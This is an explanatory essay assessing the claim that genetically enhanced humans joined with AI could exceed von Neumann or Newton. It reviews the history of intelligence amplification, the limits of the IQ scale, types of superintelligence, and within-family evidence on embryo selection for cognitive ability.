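# Human-AI hybrid minds and the prospect of intellect beyond any historical genius

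## The claim and the argument behind it

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Its boldest prediction about the mind is that people improved by genetics or brain implants will join with advanced artificial intelligence to form hybrids far more intelligent than John von Neumann, Isaac Newton or anyone else in history. A hybrid is a person and an AI system coupled so closely that they work as one problem-solver. Hybrids could take several forms, from a mathematician at a laptop to a mind copied into software, and evidence for one form often doesn't support another.

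Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist who was then vice-president for research at Michigan State University, summarized the argument in *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a 2015 essay for *Nautilus* magazine. He also advised the Chinese sequencing company BGI and helped found its Cognitive Genomics Lab, so half of the argument concerned his own work.

Hsu describes AI as a search through a practically endless space of possible programs for the few that behave intelligently. Evolution did that search by brute force over billions of years, and in 2015 nobody had much idea how to shorten it. Experts in a poll had predicted human-level machines around 2050 and superhuman ones less than thirty years later, which Hsu thought was probably overconfident. He expected human intelligence to increase in the meantime. Thousands of genetic variants each have a slight effect on cognitive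 ability, and by his very rough estimate, a person with the favourable version of every one would have an IQ of over 1,000. Editing embryos would therefore "eventually produce individuals who are well beyond all historical figures in cognitive ability", and he expected this process to have begun by 2050.

The two improvements would then reinforce each other. Smarter people would design better machine-learning methods, use them to learn more from genomic data, and apply the findings to edit human DNA, producing even smarter people. Hsu was already working on the genomic analysis. He used compressed sensing, a technique for picking a few important signals out of a large dataset, to predict traits from genomes, and he expected its power to jump suddenly once researchers had about a million genomes.

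The loop only matters if brainpower limits progress, and the essay gives less support for this claim. Hsu points out that a handful of people like Alan Turing and von Neumann led the computer revolution. He also quotes Noam Chomsky, who suggested in 1983 that physics and mathematics may have reached the genetic limits of the human mind, since many of the brightest students at MIT were moving to biology. That is weak evidence, because students also follow money and open problems. Hsu's better example is deep learning, which worked well in 2015 although the people building it had little theory of why. He found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding. AI has since improved a great deal with no comparable advance in theory, which counts against the claim that brainpower limits progress.

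Hsu then extends the forecast to a world where ordinary people, enhanced people, alien machine intellects and hybrids work together through speech and brain interfaces. Some human minds might move into software and combine with algorithms there. Hsu sees an early sign of "shared thought" in experiments in which researchers linked the brains of animals, including mice and monkeys, so that the animals could solve problems together.

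Hsu makes two large concessions. Enhanced people drive change for the next hundred years but are "perhaps eventually surpassed", and ordinary people are "rapidly losing the ability to comprehend what is going on around them". He softens the second by comparing it with quantum mechanics, which only a fraction of a percent of the population understands well. By some estimates 10 to 30 percent of economic output depends on the theory, and everyone is content to own a television. A sceptic could reply that the comparison is weak because physicists come from the general population and any sufficiently able student can join them, whereas membership of an edited elite would be fixed at birth. In the essay's title, the machines take "us" along, but on Hsu's own account most people stay behind, at least in understanding.

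### From Ashby to Kurzweil

The idea of amplified intelligence is older than genetic engineering, and W. Ross Ashby, who first worked it out, would have thought Hsu's starting point a mistake. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he observed that intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought hoping for a greater human mind was like the Romans considering whether to breed stronger slaves when they wanted more mechanical power, which the steam engine eventually provided.

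Ashby based his engine for thought on the idea that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Producing candidates is easy. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. Selecting the right candidate is harder, but it can be done in two stages. A man who hesitates between two plumbers, picks one, and asks his secretary to ring makes a one-bit choice. The secretary, who has to find that number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a choice of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can set a goal, such as an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and couple the economy to a machine that rejects one arrangement after another until the goal is met. The machine then does far more of the selecting than its designer.

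A workman in 1956 commanded about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby remarked that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. The number isn't literal, because IQ ranks people within a population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and has no meaning that far out. Who does the thinking matters more for the modern claim. Ashby's designer supplies the goal and the coupling, and then the process runs without him, so he can use a great intelligence without becoming more intelligent himself.

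The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted the person involved throughout. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour, which he set out in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would retrieve, calculate and plot in between. The two would be coupled so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

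To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, Licklider then conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also described a failed form of symbiosis, an automated system in which the remaining people do whatever the engineers could not automate, and so help the machine more than it helps them.

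Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that the amplified intelligence belongs to a whole system, made up of a person together with tools, language, methods of work and training. He adopted Ashby's term but said it implied no attempt to raise native intelligence. Small changes in one part of the system spread through the rest. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing came out slower and larger, and he asked how much science or commercial record-keeping a civilisation would have produced if nobody had ever had a lighter pencil. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he listed the gains he was after, from quicker comprehension to solutions for problems the person previously could not solve.

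Engelbart's yardstick was the unaided human. In 1962 that was the natural comparison, since no computer could have done the work alone. With a strong AI in the system it is too easy a test, because a person with a superb assistant will beat a person without one even if the person contributes nothing. The harder standard is synergy, meaning that the pair does better than the better of its two members alone. (Engelbart used a related word, synergism, for any whole that exceeds the sum of its parts.)

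The British mathematician Irving John Good made an argument about machines alone, without a human partner. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought this followed "unquestionably". It follows only if the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them, and he did not argue that it would.

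Good thought that close work between people and machines would produce the best intellectual feats, but perhaps only until the ultraintelligent machine existed. His example was chess, where the machine brought speed and accuracy and the player brought imagination. He saw a weakness in this division of labor, because much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master, and machines can do routine work. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value to the world at a million times that of the economist J. M. Keynes, but was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

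Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought humans back into the argument. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that become aware, networks that become aware together with their users, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called network and interface research intelligence amplification, in contrast to AI, and thought it very likely the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence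 test. He proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments to find out what they could do.

Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but reported that he could not show it. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". People evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His reasoning counts against expecting a mind to be trustworthy because part of it is human.

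Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level in 2029 and that brains would merge with AI around 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes how the merger would happen. Publishers Weekly's review of the same title quotes Kurzweil on brain-computer interfaces that extend the neocortex with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud, and mentions his suggestion that people may one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. A Cato Institute review adds that he expects the resulting AI to redesign both itself and us.

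When asked for his grounds in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil cited one graph. It shows that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 135 billion now, with growth following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The trend is real and very long, but it measures how much computation a dollar buys. It doesn't show how fast a brain could exchange information with the cloud, or what the brain would contribute once connected. Kurzweil treats phones as a slow first version of this link, but he wants a faster one. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up whose brain interface was then in pre-clinical work (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

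Of these writers, only Kurzweil forecasts a lasting union of humans and machines. Licklider and Good expected machines alone to take the lead eventually, and Hsu allowed that they might. Much of the literature that a supporter of hybrids would cite therefore describes a temporary stage of unspecified length.

### Terms, and four forms of hybrid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is a higher bar. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so a machine, a hybrid or an edited person could qualify. It excludes narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Surpassing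 every historical genius wouldn't be enough to meet the full definition, since a mind could outdo von Neumann at mathematics and still be unremarkable at diplomacy.

Intelligence amplification broadly means raising what a person can think through or solve, through tools, training, biology or implants. Human enhancement is narrower. Erler and Müller count a technology as an enhancement if it takes some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal range, or gives the person a capability that normal people lack. Their test case, the calculator, helps someone multiply two long numbers correctly but doesn't improve that person's arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic instead. They therefore class it as a useful tool rather than an enhancement, and suspect the same is true of most near-term AI advisers. They use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both tools and enhancements.

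The extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped to originate, challenges the distinction. It holds that an outside object can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably at hand, its information is easy to reach, and the person accepts that information more or less automatically. On this view, a person who always carries an AI adviser and never questions it would be reasoning whenever the adviser reasons. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial. It also has an odd consequence here, since the adviser counts as part of the mind only once its owner has stopped checking its advice.

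The choice matters for the headline claim. If the intelligence belongs to the system, as Engelbart held, then "a mind beyond Newton" describes a person plus equipment, and the person is back to normal when the power fails. Hsu's edited individuals would surpass Newton unaided. People who argue about hybrids often slide from one to the other, so it helps to keep four forms apart:

- A paired hybrid is a person who works with an AI through a screen, keyboard or voice.
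- An implanted hybrid is a person whose brain exchanges signals with an AI through a device inside the head.
- An enhanced hybrid is a genetically improved person who works with AI.
- An uploaded hybrid is a human mind copied into software and joined to other software.

### Six premises

Spelled out in full, the argument for hybrids needs six things to be true.

1. There is much room above present human intellect.
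2. Technology can reach it.
3. Gains add up when a person and an AI work as one.
4. The hybrid arrives while people still matter to the result.
5. The hybrid keeps human values and stays under human control.
6. People at large can share the benefits.

The first four support a prediction, and the last two give reasons to hope it comes true. A reader can accept the prediction without sharing the hope. Hsu argues at some length for room and reach, assumes that gains add up, and bases his timing on the expectation that AI will be slow to develop. He says almost nothing about control and sharing beyond the remark about quantum mechanics.

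The argument needs all six premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). But the premises are not independent. Rapid progress in AI makes it easier to believe that technology can reach far above human intellect, and it may also speed up genetics and neuroscience, but it shortens the period in which a human partner has anything to add. Someone who cites the latest AI results in favour of hybrids has to show that the support they give the argument outweighs the effect of this shorter period.

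The importance of each premise depends on the form of hybrid. The paired hybrid needs the least new technology, because the screen and the AI both exist. It requires problems that a better system could solve, but not room for improvement in the brain. The argument then depends on whether the person still improves the result, and for how long. Control is also in doubt if the person merely approves what the AI proposes, although a paired user can walk away from the screen. Sharing depends mostly on price and access.

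An implanted hybrid needs all of that, plus a link to the brain that carries much more useful information than eyes and fingers do. Control is also harder to maintain, because the device sits inside the head and someone else makes and updates it. Designs that require surgery are harder to share widely.

The enhanced hybrid is possible only if human biology allows much higher intelligence and geneticists can reach it safely. This is the one form that could outdo every historical genius without any AI, so whether the gains add up matters only for the further step from enhanced person to hybrid. Its disadvantage is timing, because an edited embryo needs some twenty years or more to become a working scientist, and AI will keep advancing in the meantime. Control looks easier because the person is recognisably human, but Vinge's worry about the aggression humans inherit from evolution applies fully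 here. So does the question of who shares the benefits, since adults who are already alive get nothing from an edit made before birth.

The uploaded hybrid requires the most advanced technology because it needs a working copy of a particular mind. Joining that copy to other software may then be simpler than joining a brain to it. Timing is also a problem, since anyone who can build a human mind in software may be able to build a better one without copying anybody. Keeping human values is a stricter requirement for a mind that can edit and enlarge itself. Vinge thought that a mind living indefinitely would have to keep growing, and asked what fellow feeling it could have for the person it had started as.

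## What it would mean to exceed every genius in history

People who predict minds far beyond von Neumann or Newton are comparing intellects on some scale, usually IQ. IQ is poorly suited to this comparison because the scale ends at about the level of those two men.

### What an IQ score measures

To make an IQ test, a publisher gives the questions to a few thousand people, ranks them by score, and converts each rank to a position on a bell curve, where one standard deviation (SD) is 15 points. Scoring higher than 84 percent of people gives an IQ of 115, and scoring higher than 98 percent gives about 130. A person's IQ is therefore defined only by comparison with other people, unlike their height in centimetres.

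So few people reach the top of the IQ scale that tests cannot rank them. In the reference sample for the main Wechsler test for children, only 16 of 2,200 children reached 150 on any composite score, according to *Extended Norms*, a technical report by Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019). Russell Warne, a psychologist at a company that sells a rival test, writes in *What Does an IQ of 165 Mean?* that the two leading tests for adults stop at 160 on their standard scales. He adds that many famous higher scores come from an obsolete formula, mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old scored 150 under that formula, but we can infer little from the score about how rare the child was.

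The bell curve still allows a rough calculation of the highest IQ score that could describe a real rank. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and first place among them would be 6.3 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 195. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people have been born so far. First place among all of them would be 6.7 SD above the mean, or about 201. Scientific American's article of the same title calls the 117 billion far too small, but even ten times as many people would raise the top score only to about 206.

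| IQ | SDs above the mean | People at or above it | What the rank means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | a common cut-off for gifted classes |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | the ceiling of the main adult tests |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million | about 400 people alive today |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.2 billion | first among the living |
| 201 | 6.7 | 1 in 117 billion | first among everyone ever born |
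| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ | no possible rank |

Hsu's figure of over 1,000, which he reached by adding up genetic effects, therefore can't be an IQ in the ordinary sense. A new mind that outdid everyone in history would score about 201 whether it beat the previous best slightly or enormously. Some published tests also include scores that imply impossible ranks. Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler tests, extended its children's scale to 210 at the request of an association for gifted children. On the bell curve, a score of 210 corresponds to one person in nine trillion, which is about 76 times the number of people ever born. The highest full-scale score among the 108 gifted children whom Raiford and colleagues used to check the new scale was 162.

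A defender of Hsu could reply that he means distance along the underlying trait, regardless of rank. That makes sense for traits with a countable unit, such as egg-laying. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, points out that wild chickens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day, so breeding has taken the trait far outside its natural range. Intelligence has no such unit, and until somebody finds one, "60 SD smarter" means sixty times the gap between an average person and one at the 84th percentile, with no way to check that the gaps add up.

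Ranking Newton against people alive now is also difficult because raw scores on some IQ tests rose by as much as 30 points over the twentieth century. Because of this trend, called the Flynn effect, an average performance from 1900 would earn a low score against today's norms. Hsu attributes much of the rise to better conditions and more schooling, since American adults in 1900 had about seven years of schooling. He warns against concluding that past geniuses were inferior to today's. An IQ score compares people who grew up at the same time, and no existing test can rank all 117 billion people who have ever lived.

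### Evidence from the far tail

High scores go with scientific success within the range that tests can measure. In *A Psychologist Examines 64 Eminent Scientists* (1952), the psychologist Anne Roe described testing 64 leading American researchers. Standard tests were too easy for them, so she built her own from hard verbal, spatial and mathematical problems. To convert the results to IQ, she gave the same problems to doctoral students who had also taken ordinary tests. The scientists' median scores were 166 for verbal problems, 154 for mathematical ones and 137 for spatial ones, and the lowest verbal score was 121.

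Roe's highest scores are much less reliable. The mathematical test was too easy for the physicists, so only the others took it in full, and three of them scored 194. That score corresponds to one person in five billion, when the world had about 2.6 billion people. A conversion based on a group of graduate students cannot support scores that high. Roe also tested her scientists in middle age, after decades of reading and solving problems, which may have raised their verbal scores. Her results are good evidence that eminent scientists are usually very able by any ordinary standard, but they don't reliably show how able the very best of them were.

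Studies that start with children avoid part of this problem, because the scores come before the careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth and a related centre at Johns Hopkins University began by admitting adolescents who scored in the top 1 percent on university entrance exams. Nature (2016) lists the mathematicians Terence Tao and Lenhard Ng, Google's Sergey Brin, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Lady Gaga among those who passed through the centre. Data from Jonathan Wai, a psychologist who combined 11 such studies, can show that eminent people come disproportionately from the top 1 percent. The magazine also quotes him as saying that children in the top 1 percent "tend to become" eminent scientists, chief executives, senators and billionaires. That can't be literally true, because the top 1 percent of Americans is over three million people and the Senate has a hundred seats.

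Comparisons within the gifted group are more useful. Hsu reports that participants who scored at the one-in-10,000 level by age 13 were much more likely to earn doctorates, publish, get tenure or file patents than those who barely qualified for the group. This counts against the popular idea that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. But one in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of about 156, and filing a patent is a much smaller achievement than developing general relativity. Nobody has comparable data on people with an IQ of 180, let alone on anyone beyond the historical range.

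A single test score is a weak guide to an individual's ability. The physicist Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize, scored 124 on a school test. *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017), a blog essay on how far one person's scores can vary, mentions the suggestion that the test favoured verbal over mathematical ability. A low ceiling could also have reduced his score, since a maximum of 135 in mathematics and a score of 115 in verbal skills would average 125. According to a history of genius research on Creativity Portal, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following 1,528 high-scoring children in the 1920s, most of whom scored 140 or above. His team tested and rejected two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both went on to win Nobel Prizes in physics. Alvarez was later one of Roe's 64.

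Some of these misses are measurement error, but others suggest that genius takes more than ability. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has studied eminent creators for decades, argues that a great scientist also needs the drive to produce a lot of work, deep knowledge of a field, good timing and luck. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently within a few years of each other, which suggests that mathematics had by then advanced far enough to make it possible. Luck played a large part in the career of Srinivasa Ramanujan, whom *Giftedness and Genius* contrasts with the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy was a brilliant pupil who won one scholarship after another, and any talent search would have found him. Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras who posted his formulas to strangers, and other mathematicians had passed over his work before Hardy read it.

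If Simonton is right, a technology that raises intelligence improves one ingredient of genius. A good AI partner might also supply knowledge. Neither would provide a field ripe for discovery, and many enhanced people would exhaust such fields faster.

### The case of von Neumann

Supporters of the hybrid argument often cite von Neumann because his admirers were themselves so impressive. The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe said von Neumann's brain seemed to belong to "another species", and in Nautilus, Hsu treats this remark as proof of how far human ability can range. Hsu's lecture notes add three more accounts. Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was faster than the student. Eugene Wigner, who knew Einstein, Heisenberg and Dirac, said none of them had as quick a mind as von Neumann. The mathematician Herman Goldstine once asked von Neumann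 how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins, and he recited it for ten or fifteen minutes until Goldstine stopped him.

The stories about von Neumann come from honest, expert witnesses and show that he astonished people who were not easily impressed, but they don't measure his ability. Only Goldstine tried anything like an experiment, using a book Goldstine had chosen. The stories are mostly about speed and memory, and Wigner himself thought Einstein's understanding went deeper.

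Hsu guesses that von Neumann "might be +6 SD". That would make him one in a billion, so about eight people alive today would be his equals. Perhaps they exist but lack whatever else genius requires, or perhaps the guess is wrong, and no available evidence can show which.

### Better yardsticks

Problems solved are a better measure than scores, provided that able people have already tried the problems and failed, and that outsiders can check the answers. But any physics student today can solve problems that defeated Newton, using textbooks written by his successors. Researchers could remove that advantage from an AI by training it only on texts from before 1905, then see whether it discovers relativity. They can't do the same with a hybrid, because its human member grew up after Einstein. A hybrid therefore has to be tested on problems that are still open, against living experts with the same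 tools.

The time taken also matters, and it has to include all the work. If ten thousand copies of a program solve a problem in a week, that is about 190 years of work.

Bostrom's test for a superior mind, which he was already using in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), requires superiority in practically every field. Einstein and Newton would both have failed it because they were specialists.

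The last measure is reliability, which stories about geniuses tend to omit because people remember the successes. Newton, for example, also spent years on alchemy. In long reasoning, the error rate can matter more than the best single performance. A chain of fifty steps is correct 61 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, but only about once in 200 attempts if each is 90 percent reliable.

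### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways for a mind to be superhuman, and a hybrid might achieve one without the others.

A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom says the copy would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a fall from one metre would seem to last about an hour and a quarter. At a million times human speed, the copy would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

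EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance across very general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. An example would be a million copies of one excellent researcher that share their memories and divide up the work. Ordinary institutions don't qualify, although a large physics department solves more problems than Newton did. Collectives do badly at work that is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner.

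A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice at any speed or in any number. The usual analogy is with animals. In *Re: Genius dogs*, a mailing-list reply to Bostrom, Anders Sandberg (1997) wrote that a dog uploaded into a computer "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". One objection is that quality is only speed, because a person with enough paper could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. But the person would die long before finishing, and wouldn't understand the result any more than a clerk understands a proof by copying it out.

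Bostrom thinks that each kind could eventually build the others. The differences matter sooner for hybrids, because part of the system may be a living brain. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, but if the person still does a tenth of the work at ordinary speed, the whole system can be at most ten times faster. Only an uploaded hybrid escapes that limit completely. The claim about Newton is most interesting when it concerns quality, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

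### Problems that wait on the world

Intellect alone cannot answer some questions, because the answers depend on facts that nobody has collected. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012, after they had built a large enough collider. Testing whether a drug taken at fifty prevents dementia at eighty takes thirty years. Thinking faster would only make such waits feel longer, so that for Bostrom's software brain, running at ten thousand times human speed, a cell culture that takes a day to grow would seem to take 27 years.

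Experiments also tend to get harder as a field matures. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist describes research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The discoverers put a flake on a base, attached a few wires, took measurements at low temperature and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking two graphene sheets with an insulating layer between them, wiring the stack at exact points and then destroying the base, without spoiling any surface.

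Another participant blames organisation instead and, using four lists of major advances, reports that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. Much of that fall may come from how such lists are made. If historians name a similar number of great advances for each period, the number per scientist has to fall as the profession grows.

Better minds choose better experiments, which is the best reply to all this. Suppose a thousand explanations are equally likely and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can always design an experiment that rules out half of those remaining needs ten. That cuts the laboratory work by 98 percent, but no researcher, however intelligent, can do better than about ten unless something already known rules out some of the explanations.

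Sometimes existing data are enough to make a discovery. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without new measurements. Nobody knows how many more such explanations could be found from data people already have.

How much a greater-than-human intellect could achieve therefore depends on the field. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. So even if the subject had reached the limits of the human mind, as Chomsky suggested, there were still discoveries to make. In medicine, a much greater intellect might find the right treatment quickly but still need years to show that it is safe.

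### Questions for a claim of "smarter than Einstein"

1. Who or what is on each side? The fair opponents for a hybrid are a good physicist with the same AI, and the AI alone.
2. Which problems did it solve? Able people should have tried and failed at them, someone independent should have picked them in advance, and outsiders should be able to check the answers.
3. How much work did it take, including copies, helpers and abandoned attempts?
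4. In how many unrelated fields does the advantage hold? If the answer is one, the claim should name the field.
5. How often does it get wrong what an ordinary expert gets right?
6. Where the subject needs experiments, did it reach the answer with fewer of them than the experts would have used?

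## How far genetics could raise human intelligence

Hsu's forecast depends on the enhanced hybrid, and estimates of how much genetics could raise a person's intelligence differ enormously. Parents who choose among their own embryos today can expect a child's IQ to be about six or seven points higher, an estimate based on measured inputs. Hsu estimates that rewriting every relevant piece of an embryo's DNA could add 900 points or more, but that figure comes from a short algebraic calculation about a hypothetical person.

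### How a polygenic score works

Genetic variants are places where people's DNA differs. To find the thousands that affect intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate each variant's effect. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of the versions they carry. For height, for instance, a typical variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*), so a score is useful only if it combines many variants.

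A genetic score can predict test results partly because it reflects upbringing. For example, it may include variants that are common in families that have been prosperous for generations, whose children do well partly because of their schools and homes. A score built on such variants can predict differences between strangers, but it is useless to parents choosing between embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes the remedy, which is to check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better. Chance decides which of their parents' variants each sibling inherits, so a difference linked to the score is very likely due to the DNA. Geneticists call this the within-family effect.

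Herasight, a company that screens embryos, published a test of this kind in April 2026. Its researchers built a genetic score for cognitive ability, mainly from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, and held out 4,642 pairs of siblings for testing. Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4 percent of the variation in results on a short reasoning test, while earlier scores had explained at most 10 percent. Between siblings, a genetic score one standard deviation (SD) higher was associated with a test result 0.355 SD higher. Without the family comparison, the figure was 0.406 SD, so about seven-eighths of the effect remained between siblings. In a second sample, of 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten, the sibling figure was 0.363 SD.

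The Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the result. When people took it twice, their results correlated at only 0.607, which is the test's reliability. This noise makes a genetic score's effect on ability look smaller than it is, and the usual correction is to divide by the square root of the reliability. That raises 0.355 to 0.46, and averaging in the American children gives about 0.45. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the child's luck on one test. But it assumes that all stable differences in test results reflect general ability, when some people may just be good at that sort of question. Another method, which combines several tests, gave 0.44.

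Herasight has not disclosed how it calculates the score, and everyone who wrote the paper works for the company and owns shares in it. All three reviewers at first asked for the full algorithm. Two later accepted the company's refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The journal's editor published it with a note that outsiders can't verify the headline accuracy. The researchers repeated their analysis with a score built from published data, which anyone with access to the databases can check, and most of that score's effect also held within families. There is therefore better evidence that the effect persists within families than there is for its size. But its persistence isn't settled either, since the researchers acknowledge another recent dataset in which the effect shrank much more when siblings were compared.

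### What parents gain by choosing

In embryo selection, parents going through fertility treatment choose which embryo to implant by its genetic results, and nobody changes any DNA. The average gain in IQ points is:

**gain = 15 × effect × 0.707 × expected maximum of n draws**

The 15 converts SDs to IQ points, and the effect is the within-family one. The 0.707 is the square root of one half, because embryos from the same parents have half the genetic variance of the population. The last term is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. For ten embryos it is 1.54 SD, so the gain is 5.8 points with the uncorrected effect and 7.3 with the corrected one.

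| Embryos | Expected maximum (SDs) | Gain, effect of 0.355 | Gain, effect of 0.45 | Gain with a near-perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The last column matches an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2014 that choosing one embryo in 1,000 would add about 24 points. Supporters of enhancement often quote the figure without its main assumption, which is that the score used to choose the embryo explains half of all variation in intelligence. On a cautious reading of the twin studies, that is nearly everything that genes contribute. With Herasight's current score, choosing one embryo in 1,000 would add 12 to 15 points, but no couple has a thousand embryos, and even ten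 healthy ones is optimistic.

All these figures also depend on the best embryo becoming a baby, but many transfers fail. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success and the parents tried the embryos in order from best to worst, the average gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.3 points to about 5.3.

The gain is also only an average. Siblings differ for many reasons the score doesn't capture, so each rejected embryo would have had roughly a three in ten chance of growing up more intelligent than the chosen one. The chance that at least one of the nine would have done so is well over half.

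In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Alexander Gusev estimated almost the same gain as Herasight but thought it unimpressive. He simulated 100,000 families that each picked the best of ten embryos. A large sibling study implied that no score of this type could explain more than 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families, and at that ceiling the gain was 6 points. The best score at the time explained 4.9 percent and gave about 3.5 points. Herasight's uncorrected effect corresponds to 12.6 percent, and most of the gap between Gusev's 6 points and the company's 7.3 comes from the correction for test noise. Gusev and the company disagree about whether the gain matters, and he points out that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

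That comparison is a little unfair, because noise averages out over many people, leaving the real gain. If every child in a population gained 7.3 points and the bell curve kept its shape, the share with an IQ above 160 would rise from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 4,500, a sevenfold increase that a country might notice. But those people would be about as able as today's brightest, and embryo selection at this strength would not produce minds outside the historical range.

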